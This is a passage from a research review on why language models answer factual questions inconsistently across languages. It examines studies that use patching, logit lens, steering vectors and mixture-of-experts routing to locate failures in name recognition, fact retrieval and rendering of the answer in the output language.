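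When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs with both names in Latin script, but only 8.5% with both in Devanagari. It correctly rejected over 99% of the non-matching pairs in both cases. In a similar test in Malayalam, the recognition rate was 48.8% with names in Latin script and 5.3% with names in Malayalam script.

Much of this failure comes from a bias towards answering no. Gopal and colleagues scored each pair by its margin, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". For names in Devanagari, the margin was usually higher for matching pairs than for non-matching ones, but it rarely rose far enough to produce a "yes". Adding one constant to every margin raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs, from 0.525 to 0.879. A classifier trained on Qwen's hidden states reached 0.933, so the constant closed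 87% of the gap between Qwen's original accuracy and the classifier's. Qwen therefore had most of the information it needed to match the names.

The researchers then used activation patching to find where the comparison happens. They took pairs that the model got wrong in Devanagari but right when at least one name was in Latin script, and copied hidden states from the successful run into the failing one. The table gives the average change in the margin for 53 pairs where the successful run had the question in Marathi and both names in Latin script.

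| Layer (of 28) | First name | Second name | Question mark | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 1.80 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 14 | −0.07 | 3.02 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 16 | −0.21 | 6.21 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 17 | −0.08 | 5.84 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 18 | −0.01 | 0.61 | 2.72 | 11.10 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 18.39 |

Copying the state at the second name has the greatest effect up to layer 17. From layer 18, copying the state at the final position has the greatest effect, because that position now holds the decision. The effect depends on the script of the names, not the language of the question. At the most effective layer, a state from an English question with Latin names shifted the Marathi margin by 6.26, about as much as a state from a Marathi question with Latin names (5.97). A state from an English question with Devanagari names shifted it by 0.11.

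The model can attend to both names only from the second name onward. When Gopal and colleagues swapped the order of the names, the effect stayed with whichever name came second. The patching therefore shows where the model compares the two names, which is a different step from recognising either one. Patching the first name had no effect, but that doesn't prove that the model recognised it correctly. The researchers also did not patch any layer before the eighth.

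As a control, they also copied states from runs about a different person. For Marathi questions, the matching person's state raised the margin by 2.09 more than the other person's did. For Hindi and English questions, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Part of the effect may therefore be a general push towards "yes" that doesn't depend on the person.

To better measure recognition in the early layers, the researchers gave Qwen each Devanagari name on its own and checked whether the resulting hidden state, when compared with the states for 601 names in Latin script, was nearest to that of the right name. Matching worked best at layer 3, where it succeeded for about half the names (51% and 46% in the two sets). Longer names were harder to match at layer 8, where the method succeeded for 41% of names with at most ten tokens but only 17% of those with more than 20. However,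 a state that isn't nearest to the right name may still contain enough information for later layers to use.

Gopal and colleagues also tested whether writing the names in Latin letters was enough to fix the problem. They converted the Devanagari names automatically with five schemes, which reduced the average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 but did not reliably improve accuracy. The usual Latin spelling, at 5.7 tokens on average, brought performance up to the level of the Latin-script questions. The automatic versions matched that spelling for at most 4.5% of names, and were often near misses such as "gamdhi" for Gandhi.

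Mazumder and colleagues found that rewriting whole questions in Latin letters helped much less than using English words, and Ai and colleagues found that transliterated names did not increase consistency. The English names that Liu and colleagues inserted may therefore have helped because the models had often seen those exact spellings. A familiar spelling could make the country easier to identify, or it could lead directly to facts that the model learned alongside it. None of these experiments separates these two explanations.

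## Do answers diverge because the fact is not retrieved?

Most of the errors that Liu and colleagues studied remained when the question included the subject's English name. In some of these cases, the model may identify the country but fail to retrieve its capital. If so, the logit lens should show that no layer ranks the right answer first at the final position, in English or in the language of the question.

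Lu and colleagues found something close to this in Llama-3.2-3B. In roughly four-fifths of the model's wrong answers, the English answer did not rank first at layer 21. For the Japanese prompts in this group, the average ranks of the English and Japanese answers also stayed below first in the later layers.

The pattern shows only that the answer is missing. It would also appear if the model mistook the subject, misread the question or never learned the fact, so researchers have looked at the steps before the answer.

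### Does the relation reach the final position?

In Geva and colleagues' account of English recall, the final position collects the relation and then extracts the object. For the prompt "The official religion in Thailand is", the top token at the final position should therefore be "religion" in some middle layers and "Buddhism" in later ones. Lu and colleagues measured how often each happens in English and in the other five languages.

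They also accepted close synonyms of the relation words. To find these, they discarded predicted tokens that are unrelated in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. GPT-4o then scored the remaining tokens from 0 to 1, and they kept those scoring above 0.8. For example, "hue" would count for "color", but "red" would not.

At layer 16, the relation word ranked first in 43.3% of English prompts and 32.65% of non-English prompts. The share of prompts where the English answer ranked first began to rise at layer 15 and peaked at layer 21 in both groups, but the peak was much higher for English prompts. On the test questions, the English answer ranked first in the middle layers for 56% of English prompts and 29% of non-English prompts. The share for French (54%) was close to that for English, Spanish (46%) was somewhat lower, and Korean (19%), Chinese (18%) and Japanese (12%) were far lower.

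Lu and colleagues conclude that the problem starts early, when the model has to recognise the task and the relation. That can explain only part of the gap, because the two groups differ by 11 percentage points on the relation word but by 27 on the answer. In English prompts the answer also ranked first more often than the relation word did at layer 16, so the model doesn't need a readable relation word to find the answer. The measure probably favours English as well, since a hidden state that ranked the Japanese word for "religion" first would be unlikely to pass a filter based on an English dictionary.

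### A vector for recall

To test whether the model could retrieve more than it did, Lu and colleagues made a steering vector from prompts that worked better. Each of these prompts contained five solved examples. The English one for religions asks for the main religion in each country, lists five countries with their religions, and ends with South Korea and a blank. The researchers ran such prompts for every relation and language in their training questions, a set $\mathcal{F}$, and averaged the hidden states at the final position:

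$$\bar{x}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{F}} x_p^{\ell}.$$

They then multiplied the average by a scaling factor and added it to the final position's state while the model answered a question without examples. They tried layers 0 to 5 and factors from 1 to 5 on validation questions. Layer 3 with a factor of 2 worked best.

The translation vector described earlier is a difference between two averages, which removes what the two sets of prompts share. The recall vector is a single average, so it contains whatever the example prompts share, including their question-and-answer format. It can't contain the answer to any particular question, because it is the same for every relation and language.

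| Language of the question | English answer ranks first in the middle layers: before → after | Final answer correct: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 18% → 42% | 2% → 36% |
| Japanese | 12% → 50% | 6% → 31% |
| Korean | 19% → 44% | 10% → 29% |
| French | 54% → 56% | 46% → 46% |
| Spanish | 46% → 66% | 36% → 54% |
| English | 56% → 68% | 61% → 72% |

The vector made the right English answer much more common in the middle layers, especially in the languages where it had been rarest. This is good evidence that the model had learned many of the facts it failed to produce. The attention heads that matter most for English recall also became more active. Disabling those heads had little effect on failed runs without the vector, but it reduced performance with the vector. The vector therefore seems to work partly by engaging the components that English questions use.

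However, English accuracy also rose by 11 points, so the vector does more than fix a problem specific to other languages. It may indicate that a short factual answer should come next, which an unfinished sentence leaves unclear.

Some of the prompts were also faulty. The Japanese and Korean examples that Lu and colleagues print for animal classes are complete sentences, "Elephants are biologically classified", so "mammal" is not a natural continuation. The Korean example for the *Iliad* asks which language Greek was originally written in. In the lens, an error on such a prompt would look like a retrieval failure, and a vector that suggests the question-and-answer format could correct it. Animal classes make up about a tenth of the questions, so such faults are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

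Lu and colleagues report that five plain examples in the prompt improve accuracy by more than the vector does. They attribute this to the examples containing information about the language and the relation, which averaging removes from the vector. Examples also supply likely answers. If the prompt lists Islam, Catholic, Buddhism and Shinto, the model has a fair chance of naming South Korea's religion by picking from the list. The vector is therefore a better test of which facts the model has stored, even though it improves accuracy less.

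The vector made the relation word rank first more often than the examples did, but the examples led to more right answers. Getting the relation to the final position is evidently not enough to produce a right answer.

### A wrong turn in multi-hop questions

Some questions require a model to retrieve two facts, one after the other. When asked in English for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly identifies the country as the United States and answers Washington. In Italian it makes two errors, identifying the country as Canada and then giving Toronto as Canada's capital. Failure to recognise the name is a less likely cause here than it would be in Arabic, because the name is spelled the same in Italian and English.

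Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, used such questions to ask whether models lack knowledge in some languages or fail to reach it. They translated 82,020 two-step English questions into seven languages and looked for the neurons and attention heads that make the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Activation patching would need a separate run for each component, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. With a prompt $x_r$ that leads to the right answer and a prompt $x_c$ that does not, the estimated effect of a component $n$ is

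$$A(n) \approx \nabla_{a_n(x_c)} M \cdot \left(a_n(x_r) - a_n(x_c)\right),$$

where $a_n$ is the component's activation. $M$ measures how far the logit gap between the right and the wrong answer has moved from its value in the failing run towards its value in the successful one. The gradient gives the change in $M$ for a small change in the activation, and multiplying by the actual difference extrapolates to a full patch. The estimate is poor when the model doesn't respond in proportion to the change.

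Sun and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, repeating the procedure to find earlier components that influenced the ones already found. To work out what each neuron does, they had GPT-4o describe it from the words it promotes and the texts that activate it most strongly. One neuron in layer 21 responds to mentions of the United States, and one in layer 24 responds to text that leads up to "Washington". Many of the neurons were important in several languages, and seven of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic.

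In the Anna Faris example, a shared head attends to the neurons for America when the question is in English and to those for Canada when it is in Italian. The researchers conclude that languages share a store of facts and that errors arise when attention fails to reach the right part of it. They offer three kinds of causal evidence:

- **Disabling components.** Accuracy fell from 87% to nearly zero when they disabled the top 50 neurons or the top 40 heads, whereas disabling random ones had little effect.
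- **Restoring components.** They disabled the neurons throughout the model and then switched back on only those found to matter for the "Washington" answer. About 500 neurons, or 0.2% of the total, brought accuracy back to over 60%.
- **Amplifying a concept.** When they strengthened the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons in the Italian run, the model answered Washington.

The first two tests show which components successful recall depends on, but neither examines failures. The 87% starting point suggests that the tests used questions the model mostly answers correctly, since on the main test set it was right only 23% of the time in English and 9% to 20% in the other languages.

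The third test does, but strengthening the America neurons gives the model the answer to the first step. The test shows that the Italian run can get from the United States to Washington. It is still unclear whether that run could have found Anna Faris's citizenship, the fact it got wrong, without help.

Sun and colleagues also retrained only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly in English and wrongly in Japanese. Accuracy in Japanese rose from 10% to 20%, and the average over all eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. Heads mostly move information between positions, so a gain from retraining them suggests that some of the facts were already in the model. But retraining the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised the average to 17.6%, about two-thirds of the same gain, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on having found the right heads.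 Accuracy in English also rose by 4 points. The study supports the view that models sometimes fail to retrieve facts they hold, but it doesn't support the researchers' broader claim that a lack of knowledge plays no part, because the model got more than three-quarters of the test questions wrong even in English.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

A question that a model answers correctly in one language and wrongly in another can also serve as a natural experiment. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* uses such questions to study GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion), which are much larger than the models in the other studies that look inside the model. In both, each layer replaces the single MLP block with 128 smaller blocks, called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts and sends the hidden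 state to the eight with the highest scores, so researchers can see directly which parts of the memory a run has used.

The questions were harder than KLAR's. They came from three collections with 783 questions in total, each available in 12 to 42 languages. GLM answered 482 of them correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. It got 292 wrong in every language and only 9 right in every language.

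For each question with mixed results, the researchers looked for experts that the successful languages used and the failing ones did not:

1. They recorded the weight that the router gave each expert, averaged over every token of the question and the answer.
2. They left out the first and last few layers, which mostly process the input language and format the output.
3. They removed experts that ranked among the most heavily used for many different questions, about 5% of the total.
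4. They subtracted each expert's average weight in that language, so that an expert for, say, Korean grammar would not stand out.
5. They kept an expert if its remaining weight was significantly higher in the languages that got the question right, by a rank-based statistical test, and if the difference was large enough.
6. They took at most 25 experts per question.

They then switched off the selected experts and asked the question again in every language. For comparison, they also switched off the experts selected for a different question, or the same number of experts chosen at random.

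| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one selected expert | 381 | 325 |
| Average number of experts switched off | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Right answers lost, question's own experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Right answers lost, another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Right answers lost, random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Wrong answers that became right, question's own experts | 3.9% | 3.4% |

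Switching off a third of a percent of the experts removed between a third and a half of the right answers, and the effect was largely specific to the question. For 69 of its 381 questions, GLM then failed to give the right answer in any language. Correct answers in different languages therefore often depend on the same few experts, as they would if the languages shared a store of facts.

It is less clear that missing those experts caused the wrong answers in the failing languages. The researchers briefly tried the reverse, raising the router's scores for the selected experts in all languages, and it didn't help. They suggest that the failing runs lacked information from earlier layers that the experts need. If so, the missing experts are a symptom of a fault before retrieval. The router chooses experts based on the hidden state, so a state that represents the subject poorly would lead it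 to choose different ones.

Averaging over the answer's tokens also makes the result harder to interpret. A run that answers "Homo habilis" and a run that names another species process different words, so they probably use different experts while writing. Some of the selected experts may therefore help write the right answer after the model has chosen it. The researchers say their method does not show whether an expert stores a fact or helps with some other part of finding it.

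They also repeated the procedure with 11 English wordings of each question instead of translations. Out of 250 questions, GLM gave mixed results on 76 and Qwen on 125. Rewording a question in English can therefore make a model fail to give a fact it gives under another wording, so some failures that look like differences between languages may come from sensitivity to wording in general.

### Unreached or never learned

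All of this evidence would also fit a model that learned a fact from English text but never learned to produce it from a Persian or Chinese question. Such a model would have no route from the question to the fact, and its error would come from training.

The best evidence for this comes from Gaber and colleagues, whose invented facts barely transferred between English and Arabic. They also trained a model on Arabic text after using a dictionary to replace each word with an English one, keeping the Arabic grammar and word order. Their transfer score, which would be 100% if the languages shared facts fully, rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. A similar change for Russian raised it from 1.9% to 23.3%, so most of the barrier remained even when the tokens had matching meanings. With a shuffled dictionary, which gave Arabic the same English tokens but the wrong meanings, the score was only 3.0%.

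*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* reports similar evidence for real facts in Persian. A model with 572 million parameters had to choose among five similar answers for each of 500 facts. After training on all the Persian text, it was right 46.6% of the time in Persian. Training without the Persian sentences that mentioned the facts' subjects lowered accuracy to 32.4%. A model that had seen no Persian scored 26.0%, so removing those sentences eliminated most of the gain from Persian training. Removing a similar amount of text at random did not lower accuracy (47.2%).

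That model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it got right in English and 24.4% of those it got wrong in English, so some knowledge did cross over. But removing every mention of a subject also removes its Persian name, so the model may have failed to recognise the subject. When the researchers put the names back in neutral sentences that contained no information about the facts, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. Having seen a name is therefore not enough. However, the neutral sentences gave the model no way to connect the name with its English equivalent, so subject resolution may still have been the obstacle.

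Work on much larger models supports the view that models store facts they sometimes fail to recall. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), the strongest models encode over 95% of the facts in a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, and their errors come mainly from recall. These failures are concentrated in rare facts and in questions that reverse the usual direction. The study varied the wording and direction of questions, so it is not direct evidence about language. But if reversing a question can stop a model from recalling a fact, asking it in another language could plausibly do the same.

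Two cross-lingual studies offer more direct evidence. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that a key cause of the gap is that answers vary more in the target language. Combining several responses raised their measure of transfer between languages by up to 12 points. If the right answer keeps appearing across repeated attempts in the same language, the model can retrieve the fact from that language, but unreliably. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that searching for an answer through several languages improved every model tested. This shows that the fact is somewhere in the model, but the model may be retrieving it only through another language.

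Comparing answers alone can't show whether they diverge because the fact is not retrieved. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge, sorts errors by whether the model is also wrong in English. It treats a fact as unretrievable if the model gets both versions of the question wrong, and as more accessible in English if the model gets only the English version right. The dispute is about the second group, which includes both facts the model retrieves unreliably from Persian and facts it never learned to retrieve from Persian.

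A better test would combine known training data with an intervention that gives the model no information about the fact. Suppose a model has read some invented facts only in English and others in both English and Arabic, and it fails on some of each when asked in Arabic. Two such interventions are adding a general recall vector and sampling many Arabic answers. If either recovers facts that the model has read only in English, the model could already reach those facts from Arabic but was failing to do so. If they recover only facts that it has also read in Arabic, the model never learned to reach the others from Arabic, and only help that carries specific information, such as the English name or a hidden state from the English run, should recover them.

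Gaber and colleagues had the training data for this test and Lu and colleagues had the vector, but none of these studies combined the two. Lu and colleagues asked about facts such as Brazil's currency and Beethoven's country of birth, which Chinese texts also mention. Most of the rise in Chinese accuracy from 2% to 36% may therefore come from facts that were already in Llama's Chinese training data.

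## Do answers diverge when the answer is put into the output language?

Sometimes the right object appears in the middle layers, but the model outputs something else. Wang and colleagues call this the main point of failure behind inconsistent answers. They studied questions that LLaMA2 and BLOOM answered correctly in English and wrongly in another language, so each model had evidently learned the fact. In their averaged lens curves, the wrong answer passes the right one only in the last layers, and individual cases support this.

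### Wrong answers that overtake the right one

In one of their examples, LLaMA2 answers a Spanish question about the capital of the Kingdom of the Netherlands. The English word "Amsterdam" is the top candidate in the middle-to-upper layers, so the model seems to have retrieved the right city. In the last layers, the Spanish candidates move up, and a wrong one ends up ranked above the right one. The usual Spanish spelling, Ámsterdam, differs from the English only by an accent, so the model had very little translating to do.

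The other example asks in Chinese for the capital of West Germany. The English word "Bonn" leads at first, and then a wrong Chinese answer overtakes the Chinese word for Bonn. Both questions have a tempting wrong answer. The Dutch government sits in The Hague, and Berlin was Germany's capital before and after its division. Both prompts also literally ask *where* the capital is, so a region's name could be a sensible reply but would count as wrong.

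Wang and colleagues print twelve such cases, including the Canada question. All concern capitals, among them those of Texas (asked in Korean), Vichy France (in Dutch) and the Byzantine Empire (in Hungarian). The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so the cases can't show how common it is or whether it holds for the other 19 relations in KLAR.

A translation failure also doesn't explain "Toronto" well, because a bad translation of "Ottawa" would more likely be a misspelling or an unusual Chinese form of the name than a different city. The last layers may instead add information about which words usually follow such a question in Chinese, where Toronto could be the more familiar name.

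### Replacing the last layers with a linear function

To test whether the last layers cause the errors, Wang and colleagues skipped them. They took the hidden state $h_n$ after a late layer $n$ and estimated the final state $h_N$ with a linear function, which they call a shortcut. If $F$ stands for everything the skipped layers do, then near the state $h_i$ of some example question,

$$F(h_n) \approx F(h_i) + J_i\,(h_n - h_i),$$

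where the matrix $J_i$ (the Jacobian) records how much each number in the final state changes when each number in $h_i$ changes. Averaging over $m$ examples gives the shortcut:

$$f(h_n) = W h_n + b, \qquad W = \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(F(h_i) - J_i h_i\right).$$

The term $W h_n$ depends on the question, while $b$ is the same for every question in a language. The approximation tends to underestimate the size of the change, so the researchers scaled it by a factor $\beta$, which for LLaMA2 ranged from 1.00 in Vietnamese to 4.75 in Catalan. They computed one shortcut per language from 25 facts per relation that the model had answered correctly, so the shortcut approximates what the last layers do when the model answers correctly.

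| | LLaMA2: before → after | BLOOM: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all languages | 71.5% → 76.1% | 43.2% → 51.7% |
| Accuracy, English | 81.4% → 85.1% | 46.8% → 58.2% |
| Accuracy, Spanish | 78.4% → 81.2% | 43.6% → 54.8% |
| Accuracy, Chinese | 53.9% → 61.4% | 35.5% → 43.9% |
| Consistency | 70.4% → 75.5% | 54.2% → 60.3% |

The shortcut removed a net total of about 15% of each model's errors. For the questions it corrected, the state at layer $n$ must have contained enough information for a right answer, even though the model's own last layers did not produce one.

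The English results make it less clear that the fault was in switching languages. LLaMA2 barely has to switch languages when the question is in English, yet its English accuracy rose by 3.7 points, compared with an average of 4.7 points in the other languages. BLOOM gained more in English (11.4 points) than in the other languages (7.9). The shortcut seems to correct some general weakness of the last layers. The better evidence of a fault in switching languages is that LLaMA2 gained about twice as much in Chinese and Japanese as in English.

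About a fifth of BLOOM's average improvement also comes from a single relation, questions about continents, on which its accuracy rose from 18.7% to 55.7%. These questions have only a few possible answers, and the constant $b$, which comes from correct answers, may simply push the model towards them.

Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut on all of KLAR, including the facts they had used to compute it. The model already answered those facts correctly, so they cannot be among the errors that the shortcut fixed. Their only effect can be to make the shortcut less likely to spoil correct answers. This could still be noticeable in small relations. KLAR has 35 facts about manufacturers, for example. LLaMA2 answers about 33 of them correctly in a typical language, and 25 of those may have been used to compute the shortcut. The reported LLaMA2 average gives this relation the same weight as the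 one for official languages, which has 602 facts.

The researchers' choice of settings is a bigger concern. For each language they searched 1,092 combinations of 13 layers, 21 values of $\beta$ and four values of $m$, and kept the most accurate. They don't describe using a separate set of facts to make this choice. The search also included layer 32, the last layer of LLaMA2, where a shortcut with $\beta = 1$ changes nothing, so the best setting was almost certain to do at least as well as the original model.

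The shortcut worked best from layer 30 of 32 in LLaMA2 and layer 21 of 24 in BLOOM. Wang and colleagues report that the models start switching language at layers 28 and 19, respectively, so the shortcut skips only the end of the switch. Accuracy was lower when they started from earlier layers, where the English word still leads. A single linear function apparently can't do the whole conversion from an English-like state to a Chinese answer as well as the model's own layers do.

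### Translating on request and during recall

Lu and colleagues tested how well Llama-3.2-3B translates answers into the output language as a separate task. They took the answers to their factual questions and wrote prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:". The model got 56.1% of these right but only 21.3% of the factual questions. They conclude that it translates better when asked to than when it has to translate while recalling a fact.

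However, the 21.3% also includes every question for which the model never found the object. A fairer comparison uses only the 792 questions for which the right English answer ranked first at layer 21. The model's final answer was right for 385 of these, or 49%, which is not far below 56%.

The pooled rate combines languages with very different results. On the test questions, the English answer appeared in the middle layers for about 45 Chinese prompts, and the model converted none of those answers into correct Chinese. Its few correct Chinese answers all came on questions where the English answer had not ranked first, so they don't show the English step that Lu and colleagues describe. French and Spanish account for about two-thirds of the cases with a visible English answer, and they raise the pooled rate.

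In English runs where the right answer ranked first in the middle layers, the final answer was right only 81% of the time. The model therefore loses about a fifth of these answers even when it has nothing to translate. In French, the rate was 72%, which is not much lower.

Lu and colleagues compared translation and recall in the MLP blocks of layers 22 to 27, which do most of the conversion in both tasks. The cosine similarity between the two tasks' neuron activations averaged about 0.5. They infer that recall fails to engage the model's best translation neurons. But they give no similarity for two ordinary recall prompts, or for successful and failed recall, so it is hard to know whether 0.5 is low. The translation and recall prompts also differ in wording.

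They then added their translation vector at layer 21.

| Language of the question | English answer ranks first in the middle layers | Of these, final answer correct | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 18% → 23% | 0% → 67% | 2% → 25% |
| Japanese | 12% → 24% | 34% → 58% | 6% → 19% |
| Korean | 19% → 23% | 40% → 69% | 10% → 24% |
| French | 54% → 48% | 72% → 81% | 46% → 47% |
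| Spanish | 46% → 49% | 50% → 64% | 36% → 41% |
| English | 56% → 56% | 81% → 76% | 61% → 59% |

Lu and colleagues highlight the rise in the third column's average over the five non-English languages, from 39.56% to 67.74%. This average gives Chinese, with about 45 cases, the same weight as French, with about 134. Pooling the questions gives a smaller rise, from 49% to about 69%.

Accuracy in English fell slightly, unlike with Wang and colleagues' shortcut, which suggests that the vector affects something specific to answering in other languages. The MLP activations during recall also became more similar to those during translation, but this is expected from adding the average difference between the two tasks.

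Better conversion accounts for only part of the improvement in accuracy, because the vector also increased the number of visible English answers. Based on the figures in the table, if the vector had raised only the conversion rate, accuracy would have risen by about 12 points instead of 22 in Chinese, 5 instead of 14 in Korean and 3 instead of 13 in Japanese.

The recall vector provides stronger evidence that these failures don't begin in the last layers. Lu and colleagues add it at layer 3, long before any answer forms, yet it raised the average conversion rate from 40% to 61%, and the rate in Chinese from 0% to 59%. Adding the translation vector as well raised accuracy in the five languages only from 39.4% to 41.2%. A model that doesn't identify early on that the prompt calls for a short factual answer may therefore find the right object and still fail to output it, which the logit lens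 would show as a late error.

### The right object in the wrong words

A model can also find the right answer but express it in a way that doesn't count as correct. Lu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B translate a Chinese question about the language family of Hebrew into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. The English answer, Afro-Asiatic, was right. The model then translated it into Chinese as, roughly, "Africa-Asia language family", which has the right meaning but is not the standard term.

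Dedicated translation software has similar trouble. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to turn each question into English and LLaMA2's English answer back into the original language. Accuracy for Spanish was 48%, compared with 81% when LLaMA2 was asked in English and 78% when it was asked directly in Spanish. They attribute the loss to the translator's handling of names. Some of it may come from strict matching that rejects valid alternative names, which also applies to the models' own answers.

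*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of errors in wording. It tested OLMo-2 7B, a newer English-centred model, by giving it three solved examples with each question and letting it write its answers freely. The model answered 62.9% of KLAR questions correctly in English, 9.8% in Chinese, 8.1% in Japanese and 7.9% in Arabic.

Von Rad and colleagues illustrate the late failure with single prompts. For a Spanish prompt, "London" ranks high in the later layers while "Londres" stays far lower. After they trained the model to answer consistently, "Londres" rises from the early layers on and overtakes "London" in the later ones. A Chinese prompt follows a similar pattern. They take this as a sign of a stronger link between the shared representation and the output language. But the change begins in the early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable, and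 a few prompts can't show what happens in general.

The training used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here each group contained answers to one multiple-choice question in all 12 languages of the training set:

- The right option earned 1 point, another option 0, and anything else −0.5.
- Getting all 12 languages right earned an extra point.

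The method compares answers across languages, so the facts that the model gets right in some languages and wrong in others influence training most.

Accuracy on KLAR rose from 7.9% to 20.7% in Arabic, from 8.1% to 16.8% in Japanese and from 9.8% to 15.2% in Chinese. It also rose in English, by about 11 points, more than in Chinese or Japanese. As with the shortcut, much of the improvement can't come from better rendering.

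Von Rad and colleagues' analysis of failures suggests the same. The untrained model's most common failure in every language was an incoherent answer, such as a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. Most of the gain came from reducing these. Such answers are hard to classify as failures of subject resolution, retrieval or rendering, because they aren't really attempts to answer the question.

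The next most common failure depended mostly on the script. In Spanish and French, the model often gave the right answer in English, and it did the same in Russian despite the Cyrillic script. In languages such as Chinese and Japanese, it more often answered in the right language with the wrong fact. Scoring only the final text would count "London" instead of "Londres" in Spanish and a wrong city in Chinese as the same kind of error.

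Training introduced nearly as many errors of answering in English as it fixed. Relations whose answers are proper names, such as manufacturers, account for 61% of the new errors in Russian, 76% in French and 73% in Spanish. Von Rad and colleagues attribute these errors to their training data, which came from Wikidata, an online database where many names have only an English label. The model may therefore have learned that the English name was the right answer. This explanation is weaker for Russian, because proper-name relations already make up 55% of KLAR.

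Their results for Russian are also inconsistent. In the failure analysis, Russian is the only language whose accuracy fell after training, but in the main results only Greek and Hebrew got worse. The failure analysis may therefore be based on a different version of the trained model.

Von Rad and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond mostly to one language. They ran parallel texts through the model, recorded how often each MLP neuron was active in each language, and selected the 1% whose activity was most unevenly spread across languages. After consistency training, the number assigned to English rose from 1,671 to 2,310, while the number for Bengali fell from 424 to 271. Since the selection always takes 1% of the neurons, more for English means fewer for other languages. Neurons assigned to languages such as Arabic and Japanese became more concentrated in the last layers. The researchers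 didn't disable any of these neurons, so it is unclear whether the shift is related to the better answers.

### When the model settles on an output language

If a model defaults to English in its middle layers, it must switch to the right language before the forward pass ends. *Language Defaults Before Content* found this default in Gemma-3 4B, where copying a state from a good translation run into a bad one switched the output to English whether or not the two runs used the same passage. At layer 16, the researchers got about the same effect by inserting the average state over all the good runs, or by adding the difference between the average states of the good and bad runs. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair of languages. The push towards English therefore behaves like a single direction that can be added to any state. The researchers intervened only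 on the first generated token, yet the rest of the translation stayed in English. An error in the language of the first token may likewise carry through a factual answer of several tokens.

The lens shows the English default even when the output should be in another language. During translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, English function words had a combined probability of about 1% at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% at layer 33. The English source text may account for part of this probability.

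The later switches to languages other than English were also harder to produce. Copying a state switched the output from Khmer to Chinese in 44% of cases, but from Nynorsk to Swedish in only 12% and from Ukrainian to Russian in 8%. The final position's state at any one layer evidently doesn't determine the exact language. The model may use other positions in the prompt, or determine the language over several layers.

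*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports a somewhat different order. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B translated "the green car" into French while the researchers inserted hidden states from a run that translated "the red chair" into Dutch. French puts color adjectives after the noun and Dutch puts them before it, so the next word shows which parts of the Dutch run have taken effect.

| Inserted state from | Most likely next word | What came from the Dutch run |
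|---|---|---|
| Early layers | French for "car" | Nothing |
| Layer 14 | French for "green" | Word order |
| Layer 17 | Dutch for "green" | Word order and language |
| Layer 19 | Dutch for "red" | Word order, language and concept |

The researchers tested three models on three kinds of construction. In eight of the nine combinations, word order appeared first, then language, then concept. In the ninth, word order and language appeared at the same time. The output language therefore comes before the concept, as Dumas and colleagues also found, whereas *Language Defaults Before Content* places the specific language several layers after the content.

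The choice of languages may explain part of the disagreement. In Gemma, switches to other widely used Latin-script languages began at layers 15 to 17, as did switches to English, and French and Dutch would probably behave the same way. But the averages in *Separating Syntax from Language* also include Chinese, Russian and Japanese. The two studies also measure different things. One identifies where the probability of a single next word changes most, and the other where the language of the whole output changes, which presumably takes a stronger intervention.

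Both of the errors that von Rad and colleagues describe could arise because the model chooses the output language late. If the last layers fail to override the English default, the model answers "London" to a Spanish question. If they override it but select the wrong word in the new language, the model gives a fluent wrong answer, as LLaMA2 did with Toronto. This explanation is still a hypothesis for factual recall, because both patching studies used translation, where the prompt already contains the content of the answer.

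The work on word order also suggests that models start putting the answer into the output language before the last layers. When Llama 3 translated a German phrase about a red apple into French, the lens ranked the English word "apple" above "red" in the middle layers, because French puts the noun first. The model was already following French grammar while its top-ranked words were still English. The same could happen in Lu and colleagues' factual prompts, most of which are unfinished sentences. If the grammar of the output language requires another word before the answer, the right English answer may not rank first in the middle layers even though the model has retrieved it.

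## How much of the error belongs to each stage, and why do studies disagree?

Wang and colleagues call rendering the main point of failure, but in Lu and colleagues' data most errors arise before rendering. The two studies count different errors and use different models and questions. When the errors are counted on the same basis, the studies' numbers differ less than their conclusions suggest.

### The split in Llama-3.2-3B

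Lu and colleagues recorded whether Llama-3.2-3B's final answer was correct and whether the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21. The table scales their counts to 1,000 non-English prompts.

| | English answer first at layer 21 | English answer not first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 161 | 52 | 213 |
| Final answer wrong | 171 | 616 | 787 |
| Total | 332 | 668 | 1,000 |

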